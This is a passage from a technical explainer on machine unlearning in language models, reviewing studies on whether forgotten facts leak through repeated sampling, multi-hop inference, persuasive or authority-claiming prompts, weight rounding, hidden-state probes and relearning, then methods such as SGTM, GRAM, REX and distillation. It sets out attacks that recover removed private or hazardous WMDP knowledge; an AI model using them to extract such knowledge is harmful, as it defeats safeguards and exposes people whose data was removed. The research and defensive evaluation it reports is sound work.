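| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE, with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The retrained model had never encountered these authors, yet with 128 tries it answered 62% of the questions correctly, which it could only have done by guessing or picking up hints in the questions. NPO's score of 0.745 is about 0.12 above that baseline, so it leaks much less than the raw score suggests. The unprotected model is 0.26 above the baseline, so by this measure NPO removed roughly half of the detectable knowledge.

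On news articles from the MUSE benchmark, NPO's score rose from 0.23 for one answer to 0.94 for 128, close to the unprotected model's 0.97. Guessing contributes to the scores here too. One question asked which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model's training data did not include the article, but one of its 64 answers gave the correct number, 669.

Repeated sampling also gives the user many wrong answers. Somebody who sees four different professions for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father can't tell which is true, unless one comes up more often than the others. This limits the harm from leaking a private fact, but it doesn't help with a copyrighted passage, because the publisher objects to the text appearing at all.

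An operator can reduce these leaks by lowering top-p. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as more answers were sampled, even at a temperature of 1. Raising top-p to 1 produced leaks even at a low temperature. However, a low top-p makes the answers less varied, and it offers no protection once someone else has the weights and can choose the settings.

RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, samples several answers to each question, adds any leaking answers to the forget set, and trains again. The resulting model gave the right answer far less often than the retrained model, which never learned the fact. This meets the goal of never revealing the fact, but not the goal of resembling a model that never learned it. The difference could also give the fact away, because if a question has only two plausible answers and the model never gives one of them, a user who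 asks repeatedly can infer that it is the right one.

### Reaching the fact through related ones

Kim and colleagues got past unlearning with an indirect question that described Hsiao Yun-Hwa instead of naming her. An unlearned fact can also leak if the model can infer it from other facts it still knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly. Researchers call a question multi-hop if answering it requires combining several facts.

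Wang and colleagues built a network of facts from the Harry Potter novels and kept the facts that each test model already knew. They looked for chains of facts that implied each target. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, much larger models than most unlearning studies use, they chose the 100 targets with the most supporting chains.

A chain is only as strong as its weakest fact, so they define its confidence as

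C(P) = the lowest confidence the model has in any fact on chain P

and score the effect of unlearning on it as

s(P) = 1 − C_after(P) / C_before(P)

If a model held a chain's two facts with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, and unlearning lowered the first to 0.6, the chain's confidence would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and its score would be 0.25. If the model answers any fact on the chain wrongly after unlearning, the score is 1. The average score over all chains ranges from 0, when all are intact, to 1, when all are broken.

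The table shows the results for NPO with a retention term. "Nearby answers kept" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that did not change.

| Facts in the forget set | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby answers kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
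| Targets and a selected few supporting facts | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Unlearning only the targets left much of the supporting knowledge in place. Unlearning all of that knowledge broke nearly every chain but, in Gemma, also changed four fifths of the answers about neighbouring facts. The researchers' own method, DUMIC, looks for sets of facts whose removal would break every chain it has found, and picks the set in which the model has the lowest total confidence. This preserved far more of the neighbouring knowledge, though in Gemma it left many chains partly intact.

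Results were worse with a kind of fine-tuning that many developers use, which takes less compute and trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. The same form of NPO scored −0.377 on Qwen when the forget set contained only the targets, meaning the model became more confident in the supporting facts. DUMIC also weakened as the list of targets grew. Its average score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

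These scores show that the facts needed to infer an answer remain in the model, but they don't measure how often a user would get that answer. Wang and colleagues tested the facts in each chain with multiple-choice questions and did not ask the model to combine them. They also picked the targets with the most chains, and most facts about a private person have far fewer. Still, a user with no bad intent could prompt the model to make the inference by asking an ordinary question about a family tree.

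Longer conversations could make such inferences easier, because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far. Several harmless answers may then together identify a profession, as scattered clues in the training data can. Reisizadeh and colleagues found a related effect within a single answer. Once a model had sampled the first token of the excluded information, it gave the remaining tokens high probability. If the user or the model has already mentioned part of the answer, the model may produce the rest without first having to sample an unlikely token. Tests that ask each question in a new conversation can't detect leaks that depend on earlier turns.

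### Translated questions and strategic prompts

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested the same unlearned models with clean queries in different languages and with a series of persuasive framings meant to elicit a leak. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on all of TOFU and applied six unlearning methods to it. Four change the weights, while the other two work only through the prompt. SPUL places a few trained vectors before the question, and ICUL supplies worked examples, including a wrong answer to the question that the model should not answer.

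| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Recovery with strategic prompts, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |

Forget quality collapsed for the two prompt-based methods as the forget set grew. Forget quality is a p-value, and a larger sample makes the same difference easier to detect, so part of the fall from 40 questions to 400 may be statistical. But NPO, SimNPO and AltPO stayed between 0.919 and 0.999 at every size, so sample size cannot be the whole explanation. On the accuracy measure used in the SPUL paper, SPUL's score fell only from 64.1% to 59.5%, so a developer relying on that measure would have missed the collapse.

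Gupta and colleagues then attacked the four methods that change the weights. A second language model wrote prompts of eight types, including role-play, claims of authority, hypothetical framing and text for the model to complete. When a prompt failed, the attacking model reworded it and tried again. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

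The rates in the table are averages over the eight types. Claims of authority and injected instructions worked best, at 82.5% to 90%, and multiple-choice prompts worst, at 45% to 70%. Completion prompts recovered 72.5% to 77.5% after NPO, SimNPO and AltPO but 95% after RMU. Even the "direct" type, which does little more than ask for a full factual answer, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. A user could innocently phrase a question that way, so this type does not clearly separate elicited leaks from accidental ones, although the retries are not typical of innocent use.

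Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), an account of the same work, describes a gap between making information look gone and making it resistant to recovery. The size of that gap is uncertain because the attack covered only one small model and 40 questions about two fictional authors. The study also gives no recovery rate for a model that never learned about them, so it is unclear how much of the 72.8% comes from lucky guesses. In one of the study's examples, the attack recovered Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an answer his surname suggests.

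The judge is another source of doubt. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. A model asked what Al-Kuwaiti's parents did answered architect and journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The judge scored this wrong answer 0.739, well above the threshold, but gave only 0.190 to a response that stated the excluded fact outright.

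The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.924 with ROUGE-L, the measure of shared wording, over 1,280 responses. Gupta and colleagues take this as support for the judge. But Reisizadeh and colleagues had rejected ROUGE-L for TOFU because a wrong answer can repeat most of the correct sentence and still score highly, and the judge may also score such answers too highly.

Some of the recoveries are beyond doubt. After NPO, one model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style, which guessing can't explain. Strategic prompts can therefore recover content even after all the usual signs of successful forgetting, but the evidence does not establish a reliable rate.

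Translated questions produced far fewer measured leaks. Gupta and colleagues asked the same 40 questions in seven other languages and counted a leak when ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) did. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The low overall rate is encouraging for accidental leaks, although ROUGE-L would miss a correct answer written in a different script from the reference. The 2.95% is not comparable with the 72.8%, because the threshold, scoring method and number of attempts all differ.

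### Rounding the weights

Someone with a copy of the weights may unintentionally bring back excluded knowledge by quantizing them, which means rounding them to fewer bits to save memory. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, but people often round the weights to 4 bits to run the model on a cheaper machine. This allows only 16 different values within each group of weights.

Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, because the retention term and a low learning rate keep the model close to its starting point. Rounding the weights can erase these changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.43 and the nearest permitted value to both is 0.4, the original and unlearned models have the same weight after rounding. If this happens across most of the network, the rounded model behaves much like the original, including on questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

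*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearned knowledge returns when a model's weights are rounded to fewer bits. The paper covered unlearning methods that try to preserve general ability. At full precision, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and after rounding to 4 bits they retained 83%. A larger learning rate moves the weights further, so more of the changes survive rounding, but it risks more damage to the model's other knowledge.

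This result is the most relevant to accidental leaks among those that involve the weights. A company could make a model unlearn a person's details, test it at full precision, and then release a version with rounded weights that reveals them. The company should test the version that users will get.

### Reading the hidden states

Even when an unlearned model never states a fact, its hidden states may still encode it. To see how, consider the last step of the computation. The model turns its final hidden state into a score Vᵢ for each token i, and then into probabilities:

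P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The hidden state can therefore hold information in a direction that raises all the scores equally, without that information affecting the output.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turned this into a theorem with two bounds:

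information in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Here μ is the average position of the hidden state along one direction, and it depends on the sensitive fact. Var(μ) and N(μ) both measure how widely μ varies from fact to fact, and τ² is the variance of random noise along that direction. ε measures how strongly the output reacts to movement along that direction. Unlearning can reduce ε, and therefore the first bound, to zero without changing the second bound. The theorem shows that a model can hide information this way, but not that any particular model does.

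To test real models, the researchers attached a new output layer, or probe, to the hidden states at each layer. They trained each probe on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set and tested it on the rest. When asked a MUSE question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, probes generally recovered more than the models' own answers revealed.

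Recovering answers this way requires the model's weights, some of the excluded answers and a training run, so it applies only to leaks that someone deliberately elicits. The probes were not tested on a model retrained without the forget set, so part of their success could come from guessing or from what they learned in their own training. On TOFU, for example, questions about the same author could appear in both the probe's training and test sets, and one answer about the author's family may give away another.

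Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reached a similar conclusion without training a probe. They studied public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each option, whereas the usual test asks for a letter from A to D. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the correct text still ranked first on most of the questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

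They also traced how the hiding works. In some models, including those that look most successful on the usual test, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the rest of the computation. Other methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, let the answer form, then suppress it shortly before the output by making certain always-active neurons (small units that make up each layer) 3 to 50 times as active. In a few of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the correct answers back to first place. For two methods, removing a single direction from the hidden states raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

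Anyone who can run the weights can easily compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer option, but the options must already include the right answer. Restoring neurons also requires a copy of the original model, and anyone who has that can ask it directly. These experiments are more useful as evidence of what remains in the weights than as a practical way to extract it.

### Training the model again

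Relearning takes more effort than prompting but can recover far more. *Deep Ignorance* found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, so a company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own documents could weaken the protection without knowing it. Someone who wants the knowledge back can choose training text suited to recovering it.

*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, an essay by a researcher on an unlearning project, explains why training on a little text may be enough to restore an unlearned ability. The structure that supports the ability never left the model, and reconnecting it to the output is easier than building it again.

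Fine-tuning on the forget set cannot properly test whether unlearning removed the facts, because it teaches them again. In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. They let an attacker fine-tune the model on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested it on other facts of the same kind that could not be inferred from the first group. If the model had lost both groups, training on one would not restore the other. 新智元 reports that accuracy on the untaught facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

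In their later hidden-state study, Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the forget set. These are their results for the MUSE news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Word-for-word continuation, before → after relearning | Questions about the articles, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
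| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS, the researchers' own method, makes hidden states harder to read by training the model to defeat probes at several layers. It resisted relearning best on these articles, but on TOFU it did no better than NPO after relearning. When given 64 tries, it still leaked on 73.7% of the TOFU questions, compared with 75.9% for NPO.

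Some newer methods reportedly achieve much larger gains. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) is based on the idea that much of ordinary unlearning is wasted on general features, which later training immediately restores. CIR finds the directions that many texts share in the hidden states and gradients, and removes them before calculating each update, so that the changes fall mainly on features specific to the excluded facts. In tests with WMDP facts on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy after relearning fell 80 times as much with CIR as with circuit breaking for biology, and 30 times as much for cybersecurity. Loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.1%.

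Those ratios compare two drops in accuracy. If circuit breaking's drop was close to zero, even a modest drop would be many times larger, so the ratios don't show how much knowledge was left. They do show that unlearning methods can avoid poor resistance to relearning.

### When a test supplies the answer

Two of the relearned models in the table, those trained with gradient difference and SimNPO, reproduced the articles more closely than the original model had before any unlearning. Recovering hidden knowledge could at most have brought them back to the original model's score of about 56.3, so the rest of the increase must have come from the fine-tuning itself.

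*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that some tests put so much new information into a model that they teach it the answer again, which testers then mistake for a failure of unlearning. It also argues that results vary widely between tasks and that many tests rely on misleading correlations. It concludes that current tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning works, and proposes that tests should add as little information as possible.

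This objection is weakest against the rounding result, because reducing the precision of a weight can't add a fact about anyone. Comparing answer probabilities in the cybersecurity models also adds nothing except the four answer options. Those options may give some answers away, as they did for nearly a third of WMDP's biology questions, so the exact share is less certain than the general finding.

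Deeb and Roger's experiment also gives the model information, but about different facts from the ones it tests. Its result holds as long as the facts in one group don't help the model with those in the other. The experiments that fine-tuned a model on part of the same forget set are much weaker evidence, at least for word-for-word copying. Retraining a model without the forget set and then giving it the same fine-tuning would show how much a model learns from the fine-tuning alone. Only the difference between that model and the unlearned one would count as recovered knowledge.

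The probes were trained on data from the forget set, so, as with relearning, they may have learned the information from that data. Without the same control that relearning needs, we can't tell how much of the information was in the hidden states.

The attacking model in Gupta and colleagues' study had no training on TOFU, so it couldn't have put the true answers into its prompts. However, the judge had been fine-tuned on TOFU, and the attacker kept rewording each prompt until the judge marked an attempt as successful. A real attacker has no such signal and would have to guess when to stop. The recovery rates therefore look more like a best-of-several score than the chance that one attempt succeeds. The leak@k study compared against a retrained control on TOFU, so NPO's excess of 0.12 over that control is a modest but more reliable estimate of what a persistent user could gain.

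Testing can also err in the other direction. After NPO, the WMDP model in the leak@k study scored 26% on multiple-choice questions however many times the researchers sampled it, which looks like perfect resistance. When they added a fifth option for not knowing, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its written answers were gibberish. RMU's results depend even more on the test, since the strongest hidden-state method in Fan and colleagues' comparison also had the highest recovery rate under strategic prompts. A developer who needs protection against one kind of leak has to test the final model for that kind and compare it with a model that never learned the topic.

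## Training a model so that its knowledge of the topic can be deleted

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that unlearning has limited effect after ordinary training because memorised text and general abilities are entangled in the same weights. A developer can avoid the problem by deciding before training which weights will hold the excluded topic. If the topic ends up only there, setting those weights to zero deletes it and leaves the rest of the model working.

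### Confining the topic to marked weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed making a model's knowledge of a topic deletable by blocking part of the gradient according to what the text is about, so that text on that topic changes mainly the weights reserved for it.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), in December 2025. It works in four steps:

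1. The developer marks a small part of every layer. In the larger of their two test models, this was 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text.
2. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups: text that is clearly on the topic, text that clearly isn't, and unlabelled text, which could be either.
3. The training program handles each group differently, as the table shows.
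4. After training, the developer sets the marked weights to zero.

| Training text | Marked weights during prediction | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as on the topic | Active | Marked only |
| Unlabelled | Active | All |
| Labelled as off the topic | Set to zero | Unmarked only |

For text on the topic, the program computes the full gradient and then sets the part for the unmarked weights to zero, so those weights contribute to the prediction but are not updated. For other text, the model predicts without the marked weights. Otherwise its predictions there might come to depend on weights that will later be deleted.

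The original version of gradient routing blocks the signal earlier, while it is travelling back through the network. This disturbs the updates to other weights and lets some of the topic into weights that the developer will keep. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two versions on the same task, the original was much less efficient. It finished training with about the same losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through.

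### Why unlabelled text also trains the marked weights

A classifier will miss some text on the topic, and SGTM lets unlabelled text change every weight. The model still stores most of what it learns from the missed text in the marked weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They had seen a similar effect when they trained a model to confine the word "California" to a single number in its hidden states. Related words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same number, although the researchers had not routed them there.

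Shilov and colleagues suggest that the process reinforces itself. If the topic is Spanish, what the model has already learned from labelled stories is in the marked weights. Those weights then contribute much of the model's prediction on an unlabelled Spanish story, so they also receive much of the correction.

To test this, the researchers turned off masking in a trained model and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the marked weights than English text did. Gradients in the unmarked weights differed only slightly between the two languages, so missed Spanish text still changes the weights that remain after deletion. The researchers suspect the direction of those changes matters more than their size.

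They also measured how much of the missed text's content stays in the model after deletion:

leakage = N / U

Leakage is the number of Spanish tokens that would bring an ordinary model to the SGTM model's loss on Spanish, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data. In one run, these numbers were 965,000 and 144 million, so the leakage was about 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from anything the filter misses. In a model with 64 million parameters, SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

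These figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to some tokens, which raises the loss even if the knowledge is still there. The researchers corrected for this in their other experiments but not in this one.

### Removing Spanish from a story model

The 64-million-parameter model was trained on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation. The aim was to remove its knowledge of Spanish. Filtering out every Spanish story would be ideal if the labels were perfect, so the researchers left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate a flawed classifier.

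Filtering got worse quickly once a few Spanish stories got through. SGTM got worse more slowly, and it removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did at every error rate above zero. When the simulated classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, SGTM did nearly as well as a perfect filter. Its advantage over filtering was especially large when the classifier found only 40% to 80% of the Spanish.

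The method made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish missed, its final loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's loss 80% of the way through training. Spanish is also an unusually easy topic to separate, since many of its words never appear in English text.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, which came to 3.7 billion tokens. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to find the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. They added no artificial labeling errors, because articles on medicine or chemistry already contain biology that a label for the whole article misses.

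They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to match each result:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
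| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| SGTM | 99% less | 38% less | 5% to 6% less |

High figures are bad for every subject except biology, where they mean that more knowledge was removed. SGTM removed the most biology, and its main compute overhead is small (the paper gives it as 6% in one place and 5% in another). The filtered models did better on general subjects because they used the same computation on fewer topics. The 38% figure is more worrying because SGTM lost far more of the neighbouring sciences than the weak filter did, even though it trained on all the articles on them. It still kept more of those sciences than the strict filter.

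The deletion was hard to undo by fine-tuning on biology again. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology to return to the ordinary model's loss. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the RMU model needed 13 million.

The SGTM model might have been slower to relearn biology only because it was a slightly worse model overall. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been only superficially removed.

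One training run can also produce two models, one with the marked weights for trusted users and one without them for everybody else. This worked poorly with the standard settings, because so few weights could learn biology that even the complete model was bad at it. An ordinary model could have matched it on biology with 85% less computation. Looser masking reduced that figure to 30% but also made deletion less thorough. Once the marked weights were deleted, an ordinary model could have matched what remained on biology with 88% less computation, compared with 99% less under the standard settings.

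### A separate module for each topic

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea of two models. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but trains the shared weights only some of the time. The developer can then switch modules on or off for different users.

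An 800-million-parameter model trained with GRAM had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. It closely matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of their total training compute. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM again removed more of the restricted knowledge than filtering did. With those modules off, the GRAM model predicted the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering left a model that predicted them as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through.

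The researchers suspect that remaining knowledge is still as high as 60% because, in small models, most progress on any subject is progress in general language, which no method should delete. Consistent with this, the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as model size grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM kept pace with filtering at every size. However, the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and their relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject.

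### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place when training begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for models that have already been trained. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models tested, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight at a time.

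The method, called REX, has four stages:

1. **Copying.** REX counts how often the router chooses each expert for hazardous text and subtracts how often it chooses that expert for general text. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference and weakens the originals.
2. **Separation.** Training continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copies, and general text only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Two extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.
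3. **Deletion.** The developer removes the copies and uses a short round of RMU to clean up what remains.
4. **Further training.** The developer puts the copies back, fine-tunes the complete model to follow instructions, and removes them again before release.

On Qwen3.5, the researchers froze the copies' weights during the second stage, so they "moved" the knowledge by copying it, redirecting the router and letting the knowledge fade from the originals.

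The researchers tested the stages separately. These are the scores on WMDP's biology questions:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
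| Copies deleted, then RMU, after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Full REX, fine-tuned with the copies attached | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

The copies hold hazardous knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. In the uncleaned Intern-S2 model, deleting the copies lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

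But the original weights hold much of the knowledge too. With the copies deleted, Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% before RMU. RMU lowered the score by another 30 points, but ordinary fine-tuning brought it back to 63.0%. Intern-S2 followed the same pattern. Fine-tuning reversed RMU's suppression in both models, while the effect of the deletion seems to have lasted.

Full REX did better because of its last stage. While the copies are attached, the router sends biology to them, so they absorb most of the knowledge that fine-tuning would otherwise restore, and removing them also removes that knowledge. This helps a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. Somebody who downloads the public version has no copies to attach, so the 63.0% figure is probably the better guide in that case. That figure comes from fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data without the life-science material, and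 training on hazardous text would presumably restore more.

REX worked better on cybersecurity. After the same fine-tuning, the three public models scored between 27.3% and 34.0%, and fine-tuning without the copies raised this only to about 36%.

General ability fell slightly. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU dropped from 82.4% to 77.2% after deletion and RMU for biology, and most of the loss across the three models was in biology and health subjects. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on those subjects after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone, so the deletion also removed harmless knowledge close to the topic.

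### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

A developer can also leave the old weights behind altogether. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the token probabilities of a teacher model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, minimised the difference

D = Σᵢ P_T(i) · log( P_T(i) / P_S(i) )

where P_T(i) and P_S(i) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i. D is zero when the two models agree completely.

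Their first experiment shows that a model can keep excluded knowledge in its weights even when it gives nearly the same answers as a model that never had that knowledge. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new model with random weights to imitate the English-only model, and both learned to match it almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained these two models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it quickly, while the new one learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

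In practice, a developer doesn't have a perfectly filtered teacher, so the researchers used unlearned models as teachers. They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every token an equal probability on text from the forget set. In each case, the student relearned the excluded material much more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as a filtered model.

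The quality of the teacher affected how well the student resisted relearning. In a second experiment, the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80% on the skills to keep and 1.3% on the skills to lose. The RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from nothing costs about as much as pretraining. To save some of this, the researchers damage the unlearned model's weights and then repair them by distillation, a method they call UNDO. The damaged weights are

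w′ = (1 − α) · w + α · β · N

where w is the unlearned weights and N is random noise. The number α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Higher values of α make relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A filter would have to label all of it.

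The results on WMDP were weaker. The researchers used Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and had only enough computing power to repair it with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its original training. They therefore set α to 0.25. The model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell by about 5 points, and other methods offered a similar balance. At α = 0.6, MMLU fell to 25%, the level of guessing. The researchers expect a company with the original data and more computing power to do better, but they haven't shown this. A company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add unlearning first at little extra cost.

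A student can also inherit the teacher's leaks. If the teacher still answers the indirect question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, a student trained on its answers to such questions will learn the answer too. Because distillation copies all of the teacher's output probabilities, it could even pass on an answer that the teacher would rarely give.

### What is still unproven

Nobody has shown that a topic can be confined in this way while training a model of the size that leading companies sell. The largest model tested with SGTM had 254 million parameters, and the largest with GRAM had 5 billion. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but these confined unwanted behaviours to add-ons on a finished model. REX also works at a practical size, with the limits described above. Roland and colleagues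 don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would strengthen the separation or weaken it.

Some topics may not be separable from the rest of what a model knows. SGTM and REX both damaged the model's knowledge of harmless sciences close to biology, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Overlap is less of a problem for a private fact, but there may be very little text to train the marked weights on. SGTM had millions of tokens of biology, while the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father might appear in three sentences. A request to delete the fact would also usually arrive after training, when it is too late to mark any weights. Roland and colleagues mention work by Ghosal and others that isolates many individual facts, though so far at only one model size.

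Deletion also doesn't remove knowledge that the model can infer. The experiments measured loss, accuracy and relearning on the topic, but did not test whether a model could work out a deleted fact from clues elsewhere. Absorption might store clues that resemble the labelled text in the weights to be deleted, but a sentence about a man inspecting a dam looks like any other sentence about engineering, so it would probably train the weights that the developer keeps. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to information supplied in a prompt.

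## Instructing or steering a model away from the topic

The easiest way to exclude a topic is to tell the model not to mention it. A developer adds a sentence to the system prompt, the text that comes before every conversation. But the sentence has to identify the topic. "Never reveal that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer" would give the fact to a model that had never learned it. "Do not discuss Hsiao Yun-Hwa's family" doesn't state the fact, but it still puts her name and the word "family" in the model's context every time it answers.

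OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the question. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors because a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with such words. The habit then spread to conversations that did not use that personality. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the instruction in a system prompt for GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had posted online. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes its opening as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures".

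OpenAI treated the instruction as a stopgap. To fix the cause, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the problem. OpenAI doesn't report how often goblins appeared with and without the instruction, so we can't tell how well the instruction worked. It also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction. Anyone who controls the prompt can remove a more serious prohibition just as easily.

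### Whether a prohibition backfires

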